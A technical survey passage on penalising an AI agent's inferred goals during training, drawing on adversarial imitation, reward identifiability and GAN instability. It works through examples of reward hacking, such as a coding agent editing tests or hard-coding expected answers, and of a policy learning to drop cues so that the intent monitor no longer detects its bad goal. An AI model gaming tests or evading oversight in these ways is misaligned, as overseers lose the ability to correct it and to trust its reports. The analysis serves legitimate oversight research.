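# Instability when agents are trained against learned models of their own intent

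## The training loop: a policy, a model that infers its goals, and a penalty

An intent penalty is an amount that an overseer subtracts from an AI agent's reward during training when a second model, also learned from data, estimates that the agent is pursuing a bad goal. If training rewards behaviour alone, an agent can do the right thing for the wrong reason, and this may become apparent only when circumstances change. Penalising the goal itself would discourage it earlier. But the agent changes as it trains, so the model that estimates its goals has to keep learning too, and each then depends on data that the other has shaped. Such pairs often fail to reach a stable state. Most of what researchers know about the causes comes from adversarial imitation, which trains an agent to copy demonstrations by rewarding it for fooling a classifier.

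Both methods build on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent observes. After an action, the environment or a scoring program returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. It maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, as in R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. For a language model, the actions are pieces of text, and the reward often arrives once, at the end, when a program runs the tests on the model's code or another model grades its answer. A policy can score well on the reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. A common example is a coding agent that edits the tests instead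 of fixing the bug.

To write the intent penalty down, let τ stand for one episode of behaviour, R(τ) for the task reward it earns, ĝ(τ) for the goal that the intent model infers from it, and c for the cost that the overseer attaches to each goal. The overseer trains the policy π to maximise

J(π) = E[R(τ)] − λ · E[c(ĝ(τ))]

where E is the average over episodes that π produces and λ sets how much the penalty weighs against the task. If the intent model gives a probability to each of several goals, the cost is the average over them.

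Suppose the coding agent might be trying to fix the bug (penalty 0) or to make the tests pass by any means (penalty 1). If it edits the tests, it earns a task reward of 1, and the intent model puts probability 0.7 on the bad goal. With λ at 0.5, its total is 0.65. An honest attempt that fails the tests earns 0, and if the intent model puts probability 0.1 on the bad goal, the total is −0.05. Successful cheating scores higher than honest failure unless λ exceeds about 1.7. The formula also uses the estimate ĝ rather than the goal itself, so the policy can raise its total either by dropping the bad goal or by changing its behaviour until the intent model no longer detects that goal.

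One round of training goes as follows.

1. The overseer runs the current policy on a batch of tasks and records what it does. For a language model the record may include written reasoning or internal activations as well as the final answer.
2. The overseer obtains labels for some behaviour, stating what goal lay behind it or at least whether it was acceptable.
3. The training algorithm updates the intent model so that its estimates fit the labels better.
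4. The updated intent model scores the batch, and the overseer subtracts λ times the cost from each episode's task reward.
5. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy on the reduced rewards, and the next round begins with the changed policy.

This is concurrent training. The overseer could instead train the model once, then freeze it and skip steps 2 and 3 from then on. That makes the loop simpler, but the policy soon produces behaviour that the frozen model never saw in training.

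### What counts as intent

Intent labels need a definition of intent. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes one from criminal law, which separates direct intent, where the actor aims at the result, from oblique intent, where the actor doesn't aim at the result but knows it is virtually certain to follow. In the textbook case of oblique intent, a man bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die although their deaths are not his purpose. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, and argues that their makers need a definition compatible with some control mechanism. An intent penalty is one such mechanism, and whoever sets the cost c has to decide whether it applies to oblique intent.

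A court can only infer intent from conduct and circumstances, whereas an overseer can inspect an algorithm directly. But Ashton notes that some reinforcement learning agents never explicitly predict the outcomes of their actions, so there may be no forecast to inspect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent in a way that an observer can test from outside. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been coming anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, since he would have lit the fire even if it was going to be destroyed regardless. In the behavioural version of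 the test, an observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes what it does.

Their main example is CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard version, the agent starts at the left end of the level and the coin is always at the right end. When other researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, it still ran to the end of the level. Being guaranteed the coin did not change its behavior, so by the definition it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change course when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. On the standard levels, both agents run right and get the coin, so an observer would have little basis for telling them apart without moving the coin.

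The same test works on language models, up to a point. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" once. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting when the user brought up bananas unprompted, and carried on when the user said "apple" instead. But the test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused the identical request when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach him how to make the explosive. More likely, the added sentence led GPT-4 to recognize what the text was.

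The definition also assumes that the observer and agent share the same causal picture of the environment, and that the observer can intervene often enough. It matches intent in the subjective sense only if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. Even in CoinRun, the researchers judged it infeasible to check every relevant combination of outcomes. An overseer therefore needs several reruns under altered conditions to assign each careful intent label, because a glance at a transcript is not enough.

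### Where the labels come from

The cheapest labels to collect are demonstrations of acceptable conduct. They show the intent model what good behaviour looks like but don't state anyone's goal, so they can't distinguish two agents that behave identically for different reasons. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn why an expert acts, rather than how, as in ordinary imitation. It involves searching for a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. A known limit is that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of planning towards it, and a preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right one.

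Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, get round that limit by collecting behaviour from tasks with known reward functions and training a network to map the behaviour to the reward. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the network recovered rewards even from arbitrarily poor demonstrations, as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. They also prove that with enough data the method approaches the best possible accuracy. An overseer could build the same kind of dataset from agents with assigned goals, as with GPT-4 and the banana, and the intent model would learn an actual link from behaviour to goal. The proof, however, requires that behaviour at the time of use come from the same distribution as behaviour in the dataset. An intent-penalty loop breaks that condition by design, because every policy update changes the behaviour, partly in response to the intent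 model's own scores. Assigning goals afresh to copies of the current policy each round would reduce this mismatch, though a goal written into a prompt may not show in behaviour the same way as one acquired over long training.

The remaining source is a small set of trusted judgements. A person examines particular episodes closely, perhaps with CoinRun-style interventions, and judges each one. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use such a set to identify reward hacking in language models and estimate that roughly 100 to 500 examples are needed. These labels are the most direct evidence about the thing the overseer cares about, but they cover only failures that people already understand. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the examples requires some knowledge of what hacking looks like in that domain.

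### The closest relative with a long record

Researchers have studied adversarial imitation heavily. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) alone draws on more than 500,000 trained agents across ten control tasks. The method derives from generative adversarial networks. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained an image generator against a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

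Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL for short), carried the scheme over to behaviour, and they reached it by way of goal inference. They proved that inferring a cost function from an expert, then training a policy on that cost, amounts to training a policy to visit situations and take actions about as often as the expert does. If that is the result, the inference step looks like a detour. GAIL skips it and lets a discriminator supply the training signal. With s for the situation, a for the action and D for the discriminator's estimate that the pair came from the expert, the objective is

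min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − β · H(π)

H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, and β is the weight on H. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, high for the policy, so that log D serves as a cost. The form here follows Goodfellow and colleagues.) Each round samples episodes from the current policy, then takes one gradient step on the discriminator and one step of limited size on the policy. The method was tested on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70 per cent of expert performance on the harder ones, and it matched the expert at steering a humanoid body.

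*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that an image generator learns from a gradient that runs back through the discriminator, while GAIL's policy receives only a reward for confusing it. An intent penalty in the loop above also reaches the policy only as a number attached to an episode.

What the discriminator converges on has an exact form. Let ρ_E(s,a) and ρ_π(s,a) be the densities with which expert and policy visit a given pair. At that pair the discriminator chooses a number y between 0 and 1 to maximise ρ_E · log y + ρ_π · log(1 − y). Setting the derivative ρ_E/y − ρ_π/(1 − y) to zero gives

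D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the policy does, D* is 0.75. If both visit it equally often, D* is 0.5, so once the policy matches the expert everywhere, the score provides no further information. The best possible discriminator thus measures relative frequency, not purpose. The derivation in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) also assumes that both densities are above zero everywhere. Without that assumption, some points never appear in training, and the discriminator's output there is undefined.

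This score can be converted into a reward in several ways, usually starting from the logit, ℓ = log(D/(1 − D)), which at the optimum equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π). *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the common conversions. AIRL uses ℓ itself, GAIL uses log(1 + e^ℓ), another variant uses log D, and FAIRL uses −ℓ · e^ℓ. If the expert again visits a pair three times as often as the policy, ℓ is about 1.1 and the four rewards are about 1.1, 1.4, −0.3 and −3.3. If the policy visits the pair three times as often as the expert, they are about −1.1, 0.3, −1.4 and 0.4. The same discriminator can therefore reward or penalize the same action, depending on the conversion. The log D reward is never positive, so it is the closest in form to a penalty.

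The parts of the two loops correspond like this:

| | Adversarial imitation | Intent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | Discriminator | Intent model |
| What it estimates | Whether behaviour came from the expert or the policy | Which goal the behaviour serves |
| Labels | Expert demonstrations against the policy's own episodes | Demonstrations, assigned goals or trusted judgements |
| What the policy receives | A function of the discriminator's score | Task reward minus λ times the cost of the inferred goal |
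| What the policy is pushed towards | The expert's behaviour | High task reward from behaviour whose inferred goal costs little |

### Who has proposed penalising intent

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post from research at OpenAI guided by Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger proposes a penalty based on inspecting the model. Inner alignment is the problem of making a model's internal objective match the one its trainers rewarded. An adversary describes a kind of situation in which the model might behave unacceptably. The training is "relaxed" because the adversary doesn't have to produce an actual input of that kind. An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is after release and how likely the model is to misbehave in it, and the penalty is the product of the two probabilities. The overseer is a strengthened version of the model, working with humans and with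 tools for reading the model's internals. In one variant, the overseer locates the model's objective and checks it directly. Hubinger thinks the whole plan depends on having good enough transparency tools.

One reader objected that a model trained on such a penalty would learn to look acceptable, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but replied that the check has to work only until a model becomes deceptive. He saw the remaining problem as ordinary overfitting to the acceptability signal, which he thought solvable. The disagreement is about how badly a policy overfits such a signal, and adversarial training provides a good deal of evidence on that.

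Beigi and colleagues come closest to penalising an inferred objective in practice. They start with a language model already trained on human preferences and try to infer what it now optimises. They train a scoring network to pick out one response by this model from a set that also includes four responses by the model as it was before that training. The resulting score equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. This inferred reward is again the discriminator's logit.

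They then split the score into many small features and label as hacking those that are unusually high on the known hacked examples. They retrain the model on the clean part of the score minus η times the hacking part, where η weights the penalty as λ does. In one test this cut the gap between the reward used in training and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41. In another, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. A further version adjusts the weight during training, raising it whenever the average hacking score exceeds a ceiling. In all these versions, the researchers infer the objective once, after the original training has ended, and keep it frozen as the policy responds.

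Other recent work includes parts of this loop. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a language model's objective from its outputs, with an uncertainty estimate, and then aligns a model to the inferred objective without a penalty. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds a penalty to reinforcement learning. A language model that stays frozen during training judges whether an answer reached the target outcome favoured by an intervention in the prompt, and separately whether the written reasoning shows reliance on that intervention. The policy loses reward when the two judgements disagree, so the penalty applies to reasoning that does not match the result, whatever the goal behind it.

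No study found so far trains an intent model alongside the agent while that model infers the agent's goal and sets its penalty. Beigi and colleagues list moving their inference into the training loop as an open challenge. The nearest direct tests are experiments that train language models against lie detectors.

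## What the learned model picks up instead of intent

Behaviour alone does not determine a goal, however much of it an observer collects. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the reward functions that make an observed policy optimal in a given environment. This large set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes all policies equally good. To choose among the candidates, they suggested preferring a reward under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives, a sensible rule of thumb that the researcher has to add to the data.

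Suppose the coding agent's test files are read-only during training. In each episode the agent can fix the bug, with an effort penalty of 0.3, or give up. Its goal is either working code or passing tests. Under both goals, fixing the bug is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and giving up is worth 0, so the agent makes the same choices under either goal, with even the same rate of random slips. An intent model that starts at even odds is still at even odds after a million episodes. Labels don't help either. If the overseer gives half the agents one goal and half the other, identical episodes carry opposite labels, and the model minimizes its loss by giving each goal a probability of 0.5.

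Later the agent gains write access to the tests and can edit them with a penalty of only 0.1. Editing now has a value of 0.9 to an agent that wants passing tests and −0.1 to an agent that wants working code. Suppose the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(5 × value), a common model of noisy choice. An agent that wants passing tests then edits them about 73 per cent of the time, and an agent that wants working code does so about 2 per cent of the time. Observing one edit therefore raises the odds that the agent wants passing tests rather than working code by a factor of about 40, although the previous million episodes had not changed those odds.

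*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states that behaviour can reveal no more about a goal than the variety of behaviours allows. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent gives at most one bit of information about its goal.

### How much the behaviour leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave no trace in behaviour, even with infinite data. One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward R with

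R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. In a ball game, Φ could be higher the closer the player is to the ball. The player then gains for approaching the ball and loses for moving away. Over a whole episode these amounts cancel, apart from a term that depends only on where the player started, so the best way to play is the same as before.

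Moving reward between the possible results of a single action also leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two results with equal probability. An agent that values them at 10 and 0 has the same reason to act as one that values both at 5. An observer therefore can't infer from the agent's choice which result it was hoping for, which is close to what a court would ask about intent.

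How much of the reward stays undetermined depends on how the agent chooses. If it makes random errors in a known pattern, infinite data determine the reward only for what the agent can reach, and only up to those two changes. A perfectly optimal agent reveals less because it makes no errors, and the frequency of each error shows how much the agent would lose by making it.

This is harmless if the aim is a good policy for the same environment, since every reward that fits the data yields a policy that is optimal there. The guarantee fails once the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever values we assign to the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives those actions those values. The proof requires a reward that can depend on the state an action leads to, and the problem is milder for simpler rewards.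 But an overseer wants an intent model largely to evaluate situations that training did not contain, and the training data constrains the model least in those situations.

Observing an agent in more than one environment helps identify its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if the randomness in an agent's choices is of a known kind, its reward can be identified from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two environments can be enough, and the open problem is choosing them well. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited, perfect feedback from one environment can't resolve the ambiguity if the relevant differences never show up in behaviour there. Moving the coin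 in CoinRun and granting write access to the tests were both changes of environment in this sense, but someone had to think of each change first.

### Goals and planning errors

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which takes a reward and returns a policy. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, so an observer who knows nothing about the planner can learn nothing about the reward from the agent's behaviour.

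Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair of planner and reward is more complex than some false ones. Two false pairs fit the behaviour perfectly and need programs barely longer than π itself: a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π, and a planner that greedily collects a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does. A realistic account of an agent's aims and biases takes a longer program than either. Also, if a planner that maximises R fits the behaviour, then a planner that minimises −R fits it too, and the two descriptions are about equally long. These two predict the same action in every environment, so adding environments doesn't separate them. The argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, but a language that avoided the problem would need to have the right answer built in.

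The reversed pair is a practical worry for the coding agent. An agent that leaves the bug in place may have wanted to fix it but failed, or may have left it there on purpose. The overseer needs to know how competent the agent is to tell which. A separate test could measure its competence, but only if the agent tries its best, which also depends on its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be learned from observing behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and mostly agree on them.

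*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's action can be understood only by considering a goal and a belief together, and that researchers are often unsure of both. It suggests studying agents with more opportunities to act, since their actions can contradict what they say. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the rationality assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, even when those assumptions allow for random errors.

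### What it takes to recover a goal

Goal inference can still succeed if its assumptions hold. The best-known adversarial example is AIRL, or adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A GAIL discriminator that has settled at 0.5 leaves no reward to extract, so AIRL gives the discriminator a fixed form:

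D(s, a, s′) = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Because the formula includes the policy's own probabilities, f is still informative when D reaches 0.5. Within f, g estimates the reward, while h has the form of potential shaping and can absorb shaping that would otherwise end up in g.

Fu and colleagues proved that g matches the true reward up to a constant if both depend only on the current state, outcomes are deterministic, and the environment links its states closely enough for g and h to be separated mathematically. The restriction to states mattered most in their experiments. In small random environments with 16 states, the restricted version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action learned how useful each action had been to the expert in that environment. When the researchers changed the environment, a policy trained on that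 reward did only slightly better than random.

They then tried harder tasks, starting with a maze in which they moved the opening in a wall from one side to the other after learning the reward. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently led a new policy to the target. The rewards learned by the other methods still favoured the old, now-blocked path. They also trained on a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied over from GAIL.

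AIRL and GAIL scored about the same on standard imitation tasks, where the environment didn't change, so an imitation score doesn't show whether a method has recovered the goal. The conditions also fit intent poorly. Whether an agent lied or made a mistake depends on what it believed at the time, and a reward defined on states can capture that only if the state includes the agent's beliefs.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) narrows the problem by assuming that every goal is a state for the agent to reach. The system sets its own goals, practises reaching them, and trains a second network to infer the goal from the resulting behaviour. Because it set the goals itself, it has correct labels for all its training data. The paper proves that the method infers the right distribution over goals if the demonstrator acts optimally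 for its goal while keeping its choices as varied as possible.

The proof has to account for the fact that agents often spend most of their time in places they don't care about. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of someone who flies for six hours to attend a three-hour wedding, which doesn't mean they like flights more than weddings. Their method allows for how hard each goal is to reach, and they show that an earlier method can infer the wrong reward because it doesn't. In simulated control tasks, their system imitated single demonstrations better than the earlier method. This included some demonstrations by experts rewarded for running or jumping, after the researchers added height and velocity to the features a goal could specify. The experiments measured the return from imitation, so they test the inferred goals only indirectly.

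*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately a learned model infers intent from behaviour. Simulated pedestrians walked to one of 24 destinations, chosen according to their preferences and their sometimes mistaken beliefs about which places were open. The simulator supplied the true preferences, beliefs and destinations as training labels. The model identified the right destination about 36 per cent of the time from half the path and about 56 per cent from the full path, compared with 4 per cent for random guessing. It did as well on pedestrians whose preferences were not in the training data. A Bayesian method with a built-in model of how pedestrians walk reached 93 per cent on the full path, so knowledge of the planner greatly improved accuracy here too.

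The model read beliefs less well. It classified 76 per cent of them correctly, but most places were believed open, so that figure is easy to reach. On false beliefs, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, peaked at 40 per cent early in training and then fell to 33 per cent as the model got better at predicting destinations. Removing the belief component changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage point. Training to predict the goal therefore put little pressure on the model to get the beliefs right.

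Doering and colleagues had to fix the list of possible goals in advance. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) can handle systematically biased behaviour by learning one policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, but it also needs such a list. An overseer worried about a goal that nobody has thought of can't put it on the list. Doering and colleagues also observe that without true labels, nobody can tell whether a model infers a mental state or has only learned something that correlates with it in behaviour. These labels do not exist for a deployed language model.

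### Shortcuts in adversarial imitation

Discriminators readily learn such substitutes. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. At first, a discriminator can distinguish the expert from the policy by features that matter to the task, such as whether the block is off the table, or by accidental ones, such as the shade of the gripper. As the policy improves, it matches the expert on the features that matter, and only the accidental ones still separate the two. The discriminator then relies more on the accidental features, so its score becomes a worse guide just as the policy starts to succeed.

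An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200 on lifting a block, but only about 30 when two irrelevant blocks were added to the table. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of the demonstrations. In a test of this explanation, starting the policy's training episodes from those same positions made the cue useless, and performance improved a good deal.

General measures against overfitting don't solve this. The discriminator has to see block positions because the target block's position matters, and a restriction applied equally to all features may weaken the useful ones first. Żołna and colleagues instead gave the discriminator observations that contain no information about the task, such as the first ten frames of each episode, and trained it not to distinguish the expert from the policy on them. With this change, the arm scored about 180 with the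 extra blocks present.

The same idea might work for an intent model. An overseer could collect the parts of episodes in which good and bad goals call for the same actions, and train the model not to tell agents apart there. Those parts can be hard to identify. In robot lifting, it is clear that nothing has happened in the first half-second, but in a long coding session, an agent may have decided how to cheat well before it takes any visible step towards doing so.

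*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how a policy trained against a discriminator that relies on accidental cues drifts towards situations that the discriminator scores highly but that may not amount to meaningful behaviour.

### Normal loss, poor play

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained GAIL on Klask, a tabletop game in which two players steer magnetic pegs from under the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. Judged by the discriminator's loss and accuracy, the training had nearly succeeded. The loss was about 0.68 and the accuracy was 55 to 60 per cent. At the ideal end point, where the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input, they would be ln 2 (about 0.69) and 50 per cent.

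The policy played poorly, staying passively near the centre of the board. In games against itself, about 20 per cent of episodes ended with a peg in a goal, which is a fault, compared with 16 per cent for a policy trained only to copy recorded human moves.

To find out what the discriminator responded to, Sohm and colleagues took moments from expert play and changed only the distance between the peg and the ball. The score fell steadily as the distance grew (rank correlation −1.0), but the logit fell only from 0.09 to 0.00, which moved the discriminator's output from 0.52 to 0.50. Being close to the ball is a reasonable sign of good play, but it is not the goal of the game. The expert had earned a bonus for staying near the ball during its own training, which its trainers faded out as it learned, and the discriminator had picked up a trace of that training.

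Sohm and colleagues don't claim that this caused the poor play. They suspect that the discriminator may have separated the policy from the expert by speed alone, because the expert never commanded speeds above 0.2 metres per second, while the policy could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65 per cent of steps. A simple speed check would have distinguished the finished policy from the expert almost every time, so the discriminator's near-chance accuracy did not mean that they behaved alike. The training procedure also froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's samples rose above 75 per cent, which probably helped to keep the figures looking normal. All of this comes from a single trained policy, so it shows that normal figures and bad behaviour can occur together, but not how often they do.

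### When the penalty falls on a correlate

An intent model with the same weakness would penalise something that merely accompanies the bad goal. Suppose the overseer labels equal numbers of honest and cheating episodes by the coding agent. The agent opened the test file in 90 per cent of the cheating episodes and in 20 per cent of the honest ones, where it wanted to see what the tests required. An intent model that uses only this feature puts the probability of cheating at 0.82 if the agent opened the file and 0.11 if it didn't. The model is right 85 per cent of the time, and its loss is 0.42, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

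With λ at 2, an agent that opens the file and cheats gets 1 − 1.64 = −0.64, and so does an agent that reads the tests and then fixes the bug honestly. An agent that cheats without opening the file, for instance by hard-coding expected answers it found in error messages, gets 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. An honest agent that never reads the tests gets the same when it succeeds, but if it succeeds only six times in ten, its average is 0.38. The agent therefore scores highest by cheating without opening the file, so the penalty discourages the useful habit of reading the tests but leaves the agent's goal unchanged.

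Not every correlate fails in this way. If the agent could cheat only by opening the file, a penalty on opening it would discourage cheating, though it would also penalize honest agents that open the file. A correlate fails when the policy can drop the cue more easily than the goal. The policy learns to do this through trial and error during training, without the agent planning to deceive the intent model.

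The loss curve gives little warning because it measures how well the estimates fit the labels, and in the example a model that read only the file access fitted them well. Further training on the same data may not correct the model. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a shortcut gives confident and correct answers on most examples, the loss on those examples flattens out, leaving little signal to push the classifier towards the feature that matters.

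The loss curve may also stay flat when the policy adapts. If the overseer keeps measuring the loss on the original labelled episodes, it stays at 0.42 while the policy learns to cheat without touching the file. The average penalty falls from 1.64 to 0.22, which looks like an agent giving up its bad goal. Careful labels on fresh episodes would expose the failure, because the intent model would assign a probability of 0.11 to cheating that now happens nearly every time. The overseer could then retrain the intent model on those labels. It would learn whatever cue marks the new way of cheating, and training would push the policy to drop that cue too.

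## Why the two learners circle instead of settling

If the overseer retrains the intent model every time the policy drops a cue, the policy and the intent model may keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. In the simplest case, each learner has only one adjustable number, so a reader can follow all of the training by hand.

The example comes from *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018), which uses it for image generators, but it carries over easily to a policy and a discriminator. The policy's behaviour is always the same point θ on a line, and the demonstrator's is always 0. The discriminator gives any behaviour x the score ψx. A high score means that x looks like the policy's work, so the score acts as a penalty on the policy. In its simplest form the payoff is the product θψ. Training changes ψ to raise the payoff and θ to lower it.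 The only Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can gain by changing alone, is θ = ψ = 0. There the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator gives every behaviour the same score.

Suppose both sides take gradient steps of size η at the same moment:

θ_new = θ − ηψ
ψ_new = ψ + ηθ

The squared distance from the equilibrium is then

(θ − ηψ)² + (ψ + ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + ψ²)

because the cross terms cancel. Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²), which is always more than 1. With η = 0.1, the distance after 100 steps is about 1.64 times what it was at the start. One lap looks like this.

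| Step | Policy θ | Discriminator ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 |

At step 16 the policy is almost exactly where it should be, but the discriminator has grown steeper over those 16 steps. The push on the policy is therefore close to its strongest just as the policy arrives, and the policy overshoots. The discriminator's slope reverses only after the policy has spent some time on the other side. Mescheder and colleagues point out that nothing pulls the slope back to zero. When θ is 0, the payoff is 0 for every ψ, so flattening out doesn't improve the discriminator's payoff even when the policy is perfect.

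Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't make the pair settle. With η = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 steps and adds 3 per cent to the distance, compared with 37 per cent at η = 0.1. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the distance stays constant and the pair circles forever. If the two take turns, with the discriminator moving first and the policy responding to the new slope, as in the intent-penalty loop, the pair no longer spirals outwards, but Mescheder and colleagues found that it cycles with no sign of convergence. Giving the discriminator several steps for each policy step doesn't make the pair converge either. With η = 0.1, the pair keeps cycling at up to 400 discriminator steps per turn and diverges beyond that.

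How much this matters outside the example depends on how varied the demonstrations are. Mescheder and colleagues trace the instability to data that fill only a thin slice of the space of possible data. Nagarajan and Kolter had proved that, for data spread over the whole space, training converges if it starts near the equilibrium. Skilled behaviour usually fills a thin slice. The Klask expert, for example, never commanded a speed above 0.2 metres per second. In directions the demonstrations never take, the discriminator's output can slope either way without causing any error on the demonstrations, and that slope keeps pushing the policy around.

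### Damping the circle

The standard remedy is a gradient penalty, which charges the discriminator for steep scores. (It is separate from the intent penalty, which the policy pays.) In the one-number game it subtracts (κ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's payoff, where κ sets its strength, and the discriminator's step becomes

ψ_new = ψ + η(θ − κψ)

The slope now decays unless an error by the policy keeps it up. Eigenvalues show the effect. Near an equilibrium, the real part of each eigenvalue gives the rate at which a disturbance grows or dies away, and the imaginary part gives the rate at which it rotates. Without the gradient penalty the eigenvalues are i and −i, which is rotation with no decay. With it they are

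−κ/2 ± √(κ²/4 − 1)

and the real part is negative for any κ above zero. At κ = 1 the eigenvalues are about −0.5 ± 0.87i, so the pair still rotates but spirals inwards. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to roughly a hundredth of its starting value after 100 steps, instead of growing by 64 per cent.

For finite steps, the damping strength κ has to exceed η, or the damping is too weak to offset the outward drift. At κ = 2 the rotation disappears and training behaves like ordinary optimisation. At κ = 10 one of the eigenvalues is only about −0.1, because the discriminator is so flat that it barely moves the policy. An overseer who damped an intent model this heavily would get a stable loop but only a weak penalty.

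Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to general networks, provided that the policy can reproduce the data exactly, the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data, and training starts close enough to the equilibrium. In practice, training starts far from the equilibrium, outside the region the theorem covers. In their image experiments, unregularised training soon collapsed, while a gradient penalty applied only to the real images kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

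### Two learning speeds

Another approach gives the discriminator a higher learning rate than the policy, so that it has nearly caught up before the policy moves again. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) proved that this converges to a point where neither side can improve by a small change of its own. When both sides learn at the same speed, theory guarantees only that they keep returning to a possibly very large region around the solution.

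The proof assumes that both learning rates shrink over time, with the generator's shrinking faster. It also assumes smooth gradients, which rules out networks built from ReLUs, a very common kind of unit. Most importantly, it assumes that the discriminator has a best response to each fixed generator, and that this response changes smoothly as the generator changes.

The one-number game fails the last condition because, whenever θ is not 0, a steeper slope always separates the policy from the demonstrator better, so no best slope exists. Mescheder and colleagues tried two learning speeds on this game, but they did not help. With the gradient penalty added, the best slope is θ/κ, a fast discriminator stays close to it, and the policy moves by −ηθ/κ each step, straight towards 0. A fast intent model would likewise help only if there were some limit on how confident it could become.

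### When matching the expert is not a resting point

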